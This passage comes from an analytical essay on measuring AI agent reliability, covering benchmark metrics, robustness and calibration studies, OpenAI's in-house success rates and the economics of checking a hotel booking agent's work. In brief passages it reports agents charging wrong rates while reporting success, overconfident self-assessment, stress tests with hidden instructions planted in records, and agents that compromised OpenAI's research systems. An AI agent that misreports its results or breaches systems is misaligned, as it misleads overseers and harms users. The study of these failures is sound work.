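| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
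| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Many agents that can solve a task don't do so every time. They tend to choose similar actions from run to run but carry them out in a different order. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

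Rewording requests reduced the agents' successes by about 14% on average, compared with 3% for faults and 5% for changed formats. The loss from rewording was greater on GAIA for several models. On the open web, a slightly misread request can send the agent on an entirely different search, whereas in an airline task it still leads to one of a few possible actions.

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse at it than older ones. Newer models also break fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds, which would worry a hotel, remain the most common violation.

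### Has reliability improved less than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy, their term for the success rate, rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but almost not at all on GAIA, where, for example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Part of the difference comes from the scales. In the tracker, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks but has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most reliable agent completes 74.6% and scores 0.87. The gain of 58 percentage points in accuracy looks far larger than the gain of 0.18 in reliability, but the reliability score had much less room to rise. The most reliable agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 70% smaller than the least accurate agent's on accuracy and 58% smaller on reliability,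 so a gap remains, but it is much less striking.

The two scores also rise together, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents. Predictability accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference in reliability between those two agents, and it partly reflects accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a predictability score equal to its success rate, so that score can rise without the agent getting better at recognizing its failures. This supports the view that other kinds of reliability have improved slowly. It also means the overall score doesn't separate reliability from capability as cleanly as Rabanser and colleagues intend.

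In their companion article, the researchers explain that they fixed the list of measures before running the experiments so that their expectations of slow progress couldn't influence the choice. They also accept that progress in reliability, though slower than progress in accuracy, may not be slow in absolute terms. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. The researchers doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They answer the objection that sufficiently capable agents would be reliable anyway by saying that current agents are far from accurate enough.

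### Problems with the measures

Outcome consistency can rank weak agents above better ones, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent and scores (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1. The least accurate agent in the tracker scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other 14. An agent that completes 50.3% of tasks scores only 0.55.

Combining consistency with accuracy gives a fairer comparison. With five runs per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^2 is

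pass^2 = accuracy − 5/16 × (1 − outcome consistency)

The least accurate agent has about a 10% chance of completing a randomly chosen task twice in a row. The other agent is less consistent, but its chance is about 36%, more than three times as high.

Five runs also make erratic agents look steadier than they are. An agent with a 50% chance on every task should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because by chance it will mostly succeed or mostly fail on some tasks. Rabanser and colleagues chose a formula that describes the observed runs and doesn't correct for this.

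Eight agents, including the least accurate one, have the maximum fault robustness score of 1.00, so the scores are of little use for comparing agents. The test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. With faults injected into 20% of calls, an error reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a run with ten tool calls, the agent would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one error, compared with 89% if every fault reached it.

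The weights in the overall reliability score are also a choice. Outcome consistency makes up a ninth of the score. Consistency in actions, their order and costs together counts for twice as much, so an agent that always completes a booking correctly but by different routes scores lower. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety can be useful and suggest that users drop or reweight measures to suit the job. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objects that they give little guidance on how to do this, and that correlated measures might count the same ability twice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two more dimensions, recoverability and governability, so the list is not yet settled.

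The evidence also comes from a narrow set of conditions. There are only 26 airline tasks, each benchmark has one scaffold, and neither benchmark covers fields such as medicine or law. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, which they say may overstate the reliability of agents that perform best at a higher setting.

### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench*, from January 2026, varies repetition, wording and faults in the same experiment. It summarizes the results as

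R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k, with rewording at strength ε and faults at intensity λ

When k is 1 and both ε and λ are zero, R is the ordinary success rate. At ε = 0.1, the test swaps synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the request. At ε = 0.2, it also adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. At λ = 0.2, between 15% and 20% of tool calls fail or return altered data.

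The experiment used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, in two scaffolds, ReAct and Reflexion, with two runs per combination. ReAct alternates between reasoning and action, and Reflexion also has the agent review its failures.

Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original wording to 88.1% (141 of 160) with the stronger rewording. Each task was run eight times, so two badly reworded tasks could explain the whole drop. However, the drop is in the same direction as the Princeton results, which cover more tasks and newer models. Gemini's success rate fell 7.5 percentage points with ReAct and 10 with Reflexion, so having the agent review its failures didn't reduce the drop.

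It is unclear how much faults reduce agents' success rates. *ReliabilityBench* reports drops of 7.5 and 10 points for faults, the same as for rewording. But in a separate test with mixed faults, agents succeeded in 96.25% of runs, almost as often as with no changes. If the separate test is right, it matches Rabanser and colleagues' finding that agents handle most of these faults well. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits, which block an agent that makes too many requests, and in 79 of 80 with timeouts. The paper calls rate limits the most harmful fault, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

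*ReliabilityBench* also claims that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20% to 40%, and advises companies to expect 70% to 80% success in real use from an agent that scores 90%. Its results don't support either figure. The largest gap it reports between pass@1 and pass^2 is 12.5 points, and it has no data from real use.

### Faults that agents don't notice

Other studies suggest that the high scores for fault robustness depend on the kind of fault and the measure. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected errors such as timeouts into tool calls and ran each task three times. Pass@3 barely changed, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points. A moderate drop in success probability can produce this pattern. If an agent's chance of completing a task falls from 90% to 80%, pass@3 falls from 99.9% to 99.2%, while pass^3 falls from 73% to 51%. A company that needs every run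 to succeed should measure robustness with pass^k as well as average success rate.

Nine in ten faults in the Princeton test are explicit errors, such as timeouts or refused connections. Kraishan compared such errors with plausible but wrong values. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% includes some false alarms. Telling the agents to check every result made no difference. The six models were small or fairly old, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

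Newer models also fail to notice wrong information. Xu and colleagues altered requests, procedures, earlier context and tool descriptions by removing details, adding irrelevant ones or inserting errors. Ten models lost an average of 21.8% of their original score on professional tasks and 26.4% on tasks across software applications. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0 on the professional tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores almost the same on a general capability index, fell only from 84.0 to 80.3.

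Xu and colleagues read 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on altered tasks that it had completed in their original form. Some of these runs may have failed by chance, since the agent attempted each version of a task only once. In 27 of the 30, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. A wrong room rate in a hotel's booking system is therefore probably more dangerous than an outage, because the agent may charge the wrong rate and report success.

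Lia and Dipta tested the agent in more difficult surroundings. In one task, the user asks the agent to set a particular password, but a contact has emailed recommending a different one. Other hazards include hidden instructions in records, suggestions to change something in an unrelated app, and an error that doesn't reveal whether a payment or other change went through. After such an error, retrying without checking could charge a customer twice.

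With all the hazards present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Retrying didn't make up the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93% of the clean tasks in one try, but only 44% of the altered ones even with four tries at each.

These results come from a stress test and don't estimate everyday success. In most scenarios, Lia and Dipta told the agent to read the user's messages so that it would come across the planted ones. If one request in 50 came with hazards like these, Fable 5.1's overall success rate would be 0.98 × 96.6% + 0.02 × 56.0%, or about 95.8%. An evaluator needs to know how common each condition is to turn robustness results into a success probability.

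### Can an agent tell when it has failed?

A hotel could tolerate more failures if the agent flagged them. The hotel might let the agent handle a request alone when the agent's confidence is high and send the rest to a clerk. This works only if the agent is less confident when it fails than when it succeeds.

Most evidence shows that agents are overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that every agent was overconfident on the airline tasks, though newer Claude models were modestly better. On GAIA, however, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found agents that predicted they would succeed on 77% of tasks but succeeded on only 22%. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied long runs and found that agents' average confidence was 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, but only 31% of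 the runs succeeded.

It isn't clear whether to ask an agent to estimate its success before or after a run. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before a run tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), all eight models judged the outcome more accurately afterwards. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both results may hold. The wording of the request also matters, and Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the agent to look for bugs in its work.

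Some agents' confidence ratings vary too little to be of much use. When *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models for their confidence, GPT-5.6 Sol rated nearly all its answers between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. An overconfident agent's ratings can still be useful if they rank tasks roughly by how likely the agent is to succeed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using ratings this way, and treating them as probabilities only after adjusting them against real results. If an agent succeeds in 70% of the runs it rates at 90, the hotel can treat a rating of 90 as a 70% chance of success.

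Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the hotel checks the 20% of runs with the lowest confidence ratings. If the ratings for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the check would catch about half the failures at a discrimination score of 0.75, the best in the Princeton tracker. About 6% of the unchecked runs would then be failures, compared with 10% of all runs. The most accurate agent in the tracker scores only 0.54, at which the check would catch about 24% of the failures, hardly better than the 20% a random check would catch.

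Training can improve the ratings. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome, and the training did not reduce its success rate. The agent learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. This would help with an agent like A in the hotel example, which always fails the same tasks, but would help little with one like B.

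## Estimating success from real use

Once the hotel's agent is answering real guests, every booking change it handles is also a run. The hotel gets thousands of these runs without paying for a test, and they come from the requests it cares about. But the hotel no longer controls the conditions, and it often has to work out afterwards whether the agent succeeded.

### What changes outside a test

In real use, records carry over from one request to the next. If the agent enters a wrong departure date for a guest in March, it will start from that date when the guest makes another request in April, and may get that request wrong too. Failures therefore cluster, and ten failures in a month may come from two or three separate mistakes.

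The right outcome is often unknown as well. A guest who pays $10 too much may never notice. If guests report one error in four, complaints about 2% of requests mean the agent gets 8% wrong, but the hotel can't learn that reporting rate from the complaints alone.

People also interrupt the agent. If a clerk stops it when it is about to make the wrong booking, nobody finds out whether it would have noticed the mistake in time. Staff also decide which requests to hand over. They may keep group bookings for themselves after a bad experience, or start handing them over after a good one.

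The agent and its working conditions also keep changing. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) explains that after agents compromised OpenAI's research systems in July 2026, the company temporarily shut down part of those systems and restored them with tighter restrictions. Its researchers were also moving to more expensive models, and the scaffolds changed too. Comparing the success of "OpenAI's agents" in spring and autumn therefore means comparing different agents in different conditions.

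### Work that never ends

Some jobs have no end state to check. Suppose the hotel has an agent that keeps its room availability correct on several booking websites, day and night. Instead of a success probability per task, the hotel can estimate a failure rate per unit of time:

failure rate λ = number of failures / time in operation

Six failures in 90 days give a rate of one every 15 days. If the rate λ is steady and failures are independent, the chance of t days without a failure is e^(−λt), which is 63% for a week and 14% for 30 days. With only six failures, the 95% interval is wide, from one failure every 41 days to one every seven. The rule for clean runs also applies to days. After 90 clean days, the hotel can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/90 per day, or one failure every 30 days.

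If a hotel gets three times as many bookings in August as in February, the agent's failures per 1,000 bookings will probably vary less than its failures per day. A hotel that tested the agent in February and relied on the daily rate would probably underestimate the number of failures in August.

How long each failure lasts also matters. If the agent runs correctly for 15 days on average and the staff then need 12 hours to notice and repair the fault, the websites are correct 15 / 15.5, or about 97%, of the time. Halving those 12 hours would raise this share as much as halving the failure rate.

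Success is hardest to estimate when an agent watches for problems, because most of the time there are none. An agent that always reports "all well" will therefore usually be right. For this work, the hotel should count missed problems and false alarms separately, per week or per month.

### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

The most detailed published estimates of success in real use come from OpenAI, which tracks how its own researchers use coding agents. According to its September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed and counted only those whose outcome it could establish. The main chart omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty.

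OpenAI updated the method for its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. A manager at OpenAI who knew only the 46% figure would underestimate the agents at monitoring and greatly overestimate them at writing this code. The 79% may overstate the agents' ability, though, because if most of the monitored runs had no problems, an agent could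 succeed on many of these tasks by reporting nothing.

The other 21% and 75% are not failure rates. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) says in its summary that agents failed 75% of the serving tasks, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher helped. According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention, so including them would more than double the success rate compared with counting only unaided successes.

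When a person intervenes, we also can't observe whether the agent would have succeeded alone. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents finish 46 alone and fail 24 alone, and people step in on the remaining 30. The agents' probability of success without help is then between 46%, if they would have failed all 30 of those tasks, and 76%, if they would have completed them all. Excluding the 30 tasks gives 46 / 70, or about 66%, which is right only if people are as likely to step in on runs that would have succeeded as on runs that would have failed.

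Unknown outcomes create a similar range. Suppose the grader can determine the outcome of only 60 of 100 tasks, and 46% of those succeeded. The success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. It's hard to guess whether the other 40 succeeded more or less often, because researchers leave little evidence of the outcome whether they give up and close the session or take a good result and move on.

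The grader's mistakes affect the size of the rise. If it correctly identifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures, correcting for its errors changes 23% to 16% and 46% to 45%, so the success rate would have nearly tripled rather than doubled. Random variation matters less in large groups, but at the September cutoff of 50 sessions, a rate near one half would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

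Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It concluded that some components of the work are being automated but that humans remain involved. This broadly agrees with the OpenAI figures, since an agent can do many parts of a project without being able to complete all of it.

### When users change what they delegate

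OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be entirely due to better agents.

Take an agent that succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. When 20% of the tasks are hard, its observed success rate is

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

Its users are pleased and begin to trust it with harder work. Once 60% of the tasks are hard, the rate is

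0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%

An agent's success rate can fall because users give it harder tasks, even if the agent hasn't changed. Even a much better agent can score lower. If a new version succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones, it beats the old version at both, but it scores 57% on the new, harder mix of tasks, while the old version scored 68% on the earlier mix. The rate can also climb from 44% to 68% with no improvement in the agent, if users learn what it is bad at and stop asking for it.

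OpenAI's bands for human time partly address this problem. If researchers start delegating longer tasks, those tasks fall into a different band and don't affect the two-to-four-hour rate. But two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, as the gap between 79% and 25% suggests. Suppose the two-to-four-hour band contained only monitoring, with a fixed success rate of 79%, and serving code, with a fixed rate of 25%. Increasing monitoring from none of the tasks to 39% of them would raise the band's success rate from 25% to 46%.

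This is only an illustration, but the mix of work did move in that direction. OpenAI classified the text its agents produced by type of work. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August, all types had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. Researchers were also handing over more high-level work, which would tend to lower success. The published figures don't show which effect was larger within each band.

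The agents probably did improve, since success rose in both bands and newer models also did much better on tests with a fixed set of tasks, such as the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. The doubling is good evidence that agents more often completed, without help, the work that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate. It is weaker evidence of how much more likely an October agent was to complete a task from March.

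### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The OpenAI figures are low compared with the time horizons that METR calculates from its test tasks. Naam, a technology writer, compared the two in November 2026 and concluded that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong about real work. For models matched to those used in each company, he found that 80% horizons derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114. He also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's in-house horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

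Naam makes another comparison using the most advanced models as of September 1. Benchmarks put their 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. These ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

Naam's figure of 12 minutes is believable. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of OpenAI's two bands, a logistic curve like METR's that passes through the October rates has a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure. The 16 minutes is an extrapolation, because both bands start well above it.

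The benchmark side of the comparison is less certain because it isn't measured directly on METR's tasks. Naam's figures start from the ECI, an index of general capability from the research organization Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The method doesn't assume any relationship between task length and performance, so index values aren't in units of time. Converting them into time horizons requires estimating how the index relates to METR's results, and any error in that estimate carries over into Naam's ratios.

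METR's own November results allow a rough check of Naam's ratios. Faisal reports that in those results, models such as GPT-6 Astra finished tasks of about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is between a quarter and a fourteenth as long, as METR found for earlier models, then the 80% horizon is roughly three to ten hours, or 14 to 50 times Naam's 12 minutes. That range includes his ratio of 33 but is far below his ratio of 133, so the smaller ratio seems much better supported.

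In an addendum, Naam addresses three criticisms. The first is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. The check above suggests this is a serious problem for the 133 and a smaller one for the 33.

Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's in-house results with benchmark estimates for matching models. It could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which use benchmark estimates for the most advanced models from any company. Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and that it made METR redact the most important evidence from a report on how AI is speeding up its research. Without that data, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the gap is smaller there.

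The third criticism concerns impossible tasks, and it could matter a great deal. Benchmark builders try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but a researcher can easily ask for something that can't be done. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours on possible tasks, with odds of success that fall by about 37% for each doubling of length. Its 80% horizon on those tasks is 15 minutes. Mixing in some impossible tasks at every length has this effect:

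| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on all tasks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15 minutes |
| 10% | 5 minutes |
| 15% | 2 minutes |
| 20% or more | None |

If 20% of the tasks are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% success at any task length, however good it is. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks, so a comparison at 50% would be fairer to the agents. Some impossible requests count against an agent in real work, particularly if it claims to have fulfilled them, but they are weak evidence of how long a task it can manage.

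The two horizons would differ even if both were measured perfectly, because the tasks differ. METR bases its task lengths on people new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who knows the code. If newcomers take three times as long, that alone would reduce a ratio of 33 to one of 11. METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work, which Naam attributes to the need for results that a program can check. The way companies train models may also contribute. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and math because software can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

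METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A 33-fold gap between software tests and research at OpenAI fits within that range, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. The gap is evidence against using METR's chart to predict what agents can do unaided inside a research company, which is the use Naam mainly criticizes. He also credits METR with understanding the gap and working to improve its tests.

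### What interruptions and approvals can measure

Most companies don't have records of outcomes like OpenAI's, but many can see when users approve an agent's actions or interrupt it. Anthropic's 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined such behavior across millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with its models through its API.

The study measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or the user stopped it. In a passage quoted by the website Ftrain, Anthropic compares the results with METR's estimate that one of Anthropic's models could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and the median was much shorter. Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly, because METR's is human working time, while the other is the time the agent ran, with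 pauses for questions and users stepping in. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish five hours of human work in about 43 minutes.

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share is over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, which is probably part of the explanation. But people who get bad results are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the increase may partly reflect who keeps using the agent. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically. If 16 of them and 24 of the other 80 keep using the agent, the share rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

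Experienced users also interrupt more often, particularly on complex tasks or when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This is probably because they let the agent run and have to stop it when it goes wrong, whereas users who approve every step have little need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work. Counting each interruption as a failure would therefore make the agent appear to do worse for experienced users.

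AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. The number of questions isn't a failure rate either, because a question can be a sign of trouble or what a good assistant would do. The approval rate, which Resilient Cyber puts at 93%, doesn't measure success because users give permission before they can know how an action will turn out. These records show how closely people supervise one company's agent, but someone has to check the work to learn how often it was right.

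### Getting a better estimate

The simplest way to do that is a random audit. Suppose the hotel's agent handles 5,000 requests a month. Guests complain about some, and the agent reports low confidence in others, which together makes 400 flagged requests. The hotel has time to check 200 and splits them evenly:

| | Requests | Checked | Failures found | Estimated failures in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
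| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 4,600 | 100 | 2 | 92 |

The estimate is 252 failures, or 5% of all requests. Dividing the 42 failures found by the 200 requests checked would give 21%, which is too high because the audit deliberately checked more of the suspicious cases. Checking only the flagged requests would have missed more than a third of the estimated failures. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged requests. Two failures in the 100 checked are consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%, or about 11 to 324 failures among all 4,600 unflagged requests. Next month the hotel should move most of its checks to this group.

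A random audit must sample from all the work the hotel gave the agent, including requests that a clerk finished and conversations that the guest abandoned. Otherwise the audit will have the same gaps it was meant to fill in the records.

Some failures appear only later, as when a guest arrives in June to find that the agent never confirmed the room it promised in April. The hotel therefore needs to follow each request for a fixed period, and to compare months only when their failures have had the same time to appear. Otherwise, the latest figures will look like an improvement even if the agent's failure rate hasn't changed. If half of all failures come to light within a week and the rest take up to two months, an agent with a steady 10% failure rate will seem to fail on only 5% of last week's requests.

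The hotel can separate changes in the agent from changes in the work by sorting requests into fixed categories and reweighting the results to a fixed mix, as an evaluator does with a test sample. In the earlier example, the new version succeeded on 90% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones, but the overall observed rate fell from 68% to 57%. With the original mix of 80% easy and 20% hard tasks, the new version's rate would be 79%. That is the right figure for judging the upgrade, though the manager still needs the 57% figure to estimate how many of today's requests will need repair.

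Reweighting works only if whoever assigns tasks to categories doesn't know the outcomes. Someone who knows that a task failed may be more inclined to label it hard, which would make the agent look better on easy tasks. The categories must also be narrow enough that the tasks in each are similar, but not so narrow that some contain very few tasks. A category with ten tasks and a weight of 60% can by itself give the overall estimate a standard error of nearly ten percentage points.

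When a new version of the agent arrives, the hotel can avoid much of this by running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and assigning requests to them at random. Both versions then get about the same mix of work, even in ways that nobody recorded. The hotel has to prevent clerks from choosing the version, or they will send more of the difficult requests to the one they trust.

The hotel needs to record the type and length of each intervention, not just whether one occurred. A clerk may have approved a payment, answered a question, corrected an error or taken over the job, or the guest may have changed the request. Only some of these are evidence of failure. With these records, the hotel can report how often the agent succeeds alone, how often it succeeds with help, and how much staff time the help takes. A manager may be happy if the agent finishes 70% of requests alone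 and another 25% with two minutes of help each, but not if the help takes 20 minutes each time.

None of this shows how the agent would do on requests the staff never give it. The hotel can test those with trial runs, in which the agent works on a copy of the booking system while a clerk handles the real request. The hotel then grades the agent's result without using it.

Suppose clerks now hand over 600 of every 1,000 requests, and the agent succeeds on 95% of them. The hotel draws 100 of the other 400 at random for trial runs, and the agent succeeds on 55. Its success rate on all requests would be

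0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 55% = 79%

A manager who saw only the 95% might hand over everything and expect 50 failures per 1,000 requests. The trial runs predict 210.

Trial runs best suit jobs like drafting replies or working out fees, where one message contains all that the agent needs. For these jobs, the hotel can learn what to expect from a few hundred trial runs before a guest's money depends on the agent. Trial runs work less well when the agent asks the guest a question that the clerk didn't ask, because there is no recorded answer to give it, and using a simulated guest brings back some of the problems of a test. The clerk's result can also be wrong, so a grader should judge the agent's work against the hotel's policy instead of counting every difference as a failure.

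## Is success probability a better target than a capability score?

A company with work to hand over has to decide whether an agent may act unattended, act with somebody checking, or not act at all. Suppose a successful run is worth V to the company, each run costs c, and a failure that nobody notices causes a loss of L. If the agent succeeds with probability p, an unattended run is worth, on average,

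p × V − (1 − p) × L − c

This is above zero when

p > (c + L) / (V + L)

If a booking job is worth $100, a run costs $5 and an unnoticed failure costs $400, the agent has to succeed more than 405/500, or 81%, of the time to make money. A $20 check that catches every failure before it does harm removes the $400 loss and raises the cost of a run to $25, so the threshold falls to 25%. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time, the rate Udinmwen reports for OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours, would on average earn $21 a run with the check and lose $175 without it.

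### When to stop checking

An agent whose success probability p exceeds 81% is worth using unattended if the only alternative is not using it. But a company that can check the agent's work should usually keep checking well above that threshold. Each check costs $20 and saves (1 − p) × $400 on average, so checking pays for itself until p reaches 95%.

| Success probability | Value of an unattended run | Value of a checked run |
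|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$305 | −$5 |
| 50% | −$155 | $25 |
| 81% | $0 | $56 |
| 90% | $45 | $65 |
| 95% | $70 | $70 |
| 99% | $90 | $74 |

Real checks miss some failures. If the $20 check catches 90% of failures, the agent needs a success probability of 46% to be worth using. If it catches only half of them, the agent needs 75%, only slightly less than with no check.

The person checking the agent's work may also have less to lose than the company. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker and an institution that bear different losses from the same failure. Suppose an undetected mistake causes the clerk $40 worth of trouble, and checking a booking takes $20 worth of effort. The clerk has a reason to check only if the agent fails more than half the time, while the hotel wants every booking checked until the agent succeeds 95% of the time.

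The threshold rises again when the alternative to the agent is a competent person. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) compares an agent with a chat assistant and derives the rule that the agent's reliability must match the alternative's, plus the agent's extra cost divided by the cost of a failure. The rule also fits the hotel, where a success is worth $500 more than an unnoticed failure. A clerk who gets 98% of jobs right costs $30 a job, $25 more than the agent, so the unattended agent is the better choice only if its success rate is above 98% − 25/500, or 93%.

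L is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Rabanser and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about claiming a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages. Before that ruling, the airline might reasonably have expected such a mistake only to annoy one customer.

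### The case for success probability

A company can estimate V and c from its accounts, but it has to find p by testing. Even an accurate capability score is a poor substitute for p. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If one person gets six questions right on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but not 50% better. Lewis thinks games come closer to having a proper scale, because being good at a game is almost the same as winning it.

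As with games, p for booking changes measures what the hotel wants, which is the rate of correct bookings. Raising p from 90% to 95% halves the failures and adds $25 to the value of an unattended run. The hotel can't work out what a five-point rise in a benchmark average is worth without knowing which tasks it came from.

Measuring p for each task also exposes failures that an average hides, as with the two hotel agents that both scored 50%. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a letter to NIST, describes a real case in which ten journalists put the same question to New York City's government chatbot and got different wrong answers. The letter treats such inconsistency as a security problem, because an agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests enforces the company's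 rules only some of the time.

A success probability can also determine how much autonomy an agent should have. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. In their view, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. In the hotel's case, the difference at 90% is $20 a run. The distinction helps explain why so many programmers use coding assistants that still make many mistakes.

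It is less clear how high the limit should be. The researchers at Princeton University expect autonomous work in critical settings to need between 99.9% and 99.999%. The break-even formula shows what losses would justify those figures. Rearranged, it gives the highest failure rate a company can tolerate:

(V − c) / (V + L)

With the hotel's V and c, a failure rate limit of 0.1% corresponds to a loss of about $95,000 per failure, and a limit of 0.001% to about $9.5 million. A mistaken booking change almost never costs that much, so requiring a 99.9% success rate would be needlessly strict for the hotel. A hospital or an electricity company could easily face such losses. Safety engineers already set stricter limits for more serious failures, and the US aviation regulator's target for catastrophic errors is one per billion flight hours.

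The Princeton letter also recommends ways of undoing an agent's actions, which lower L instead of raising p. If the hotel can reverse a wrong booking quickly enough to cut its cost from $400 to $40, the threshold for unattended use drops from 81% to 32%. Making errors reversible may well be cheaper than finding a better agent.

### Does enough capability bring reliability with it?

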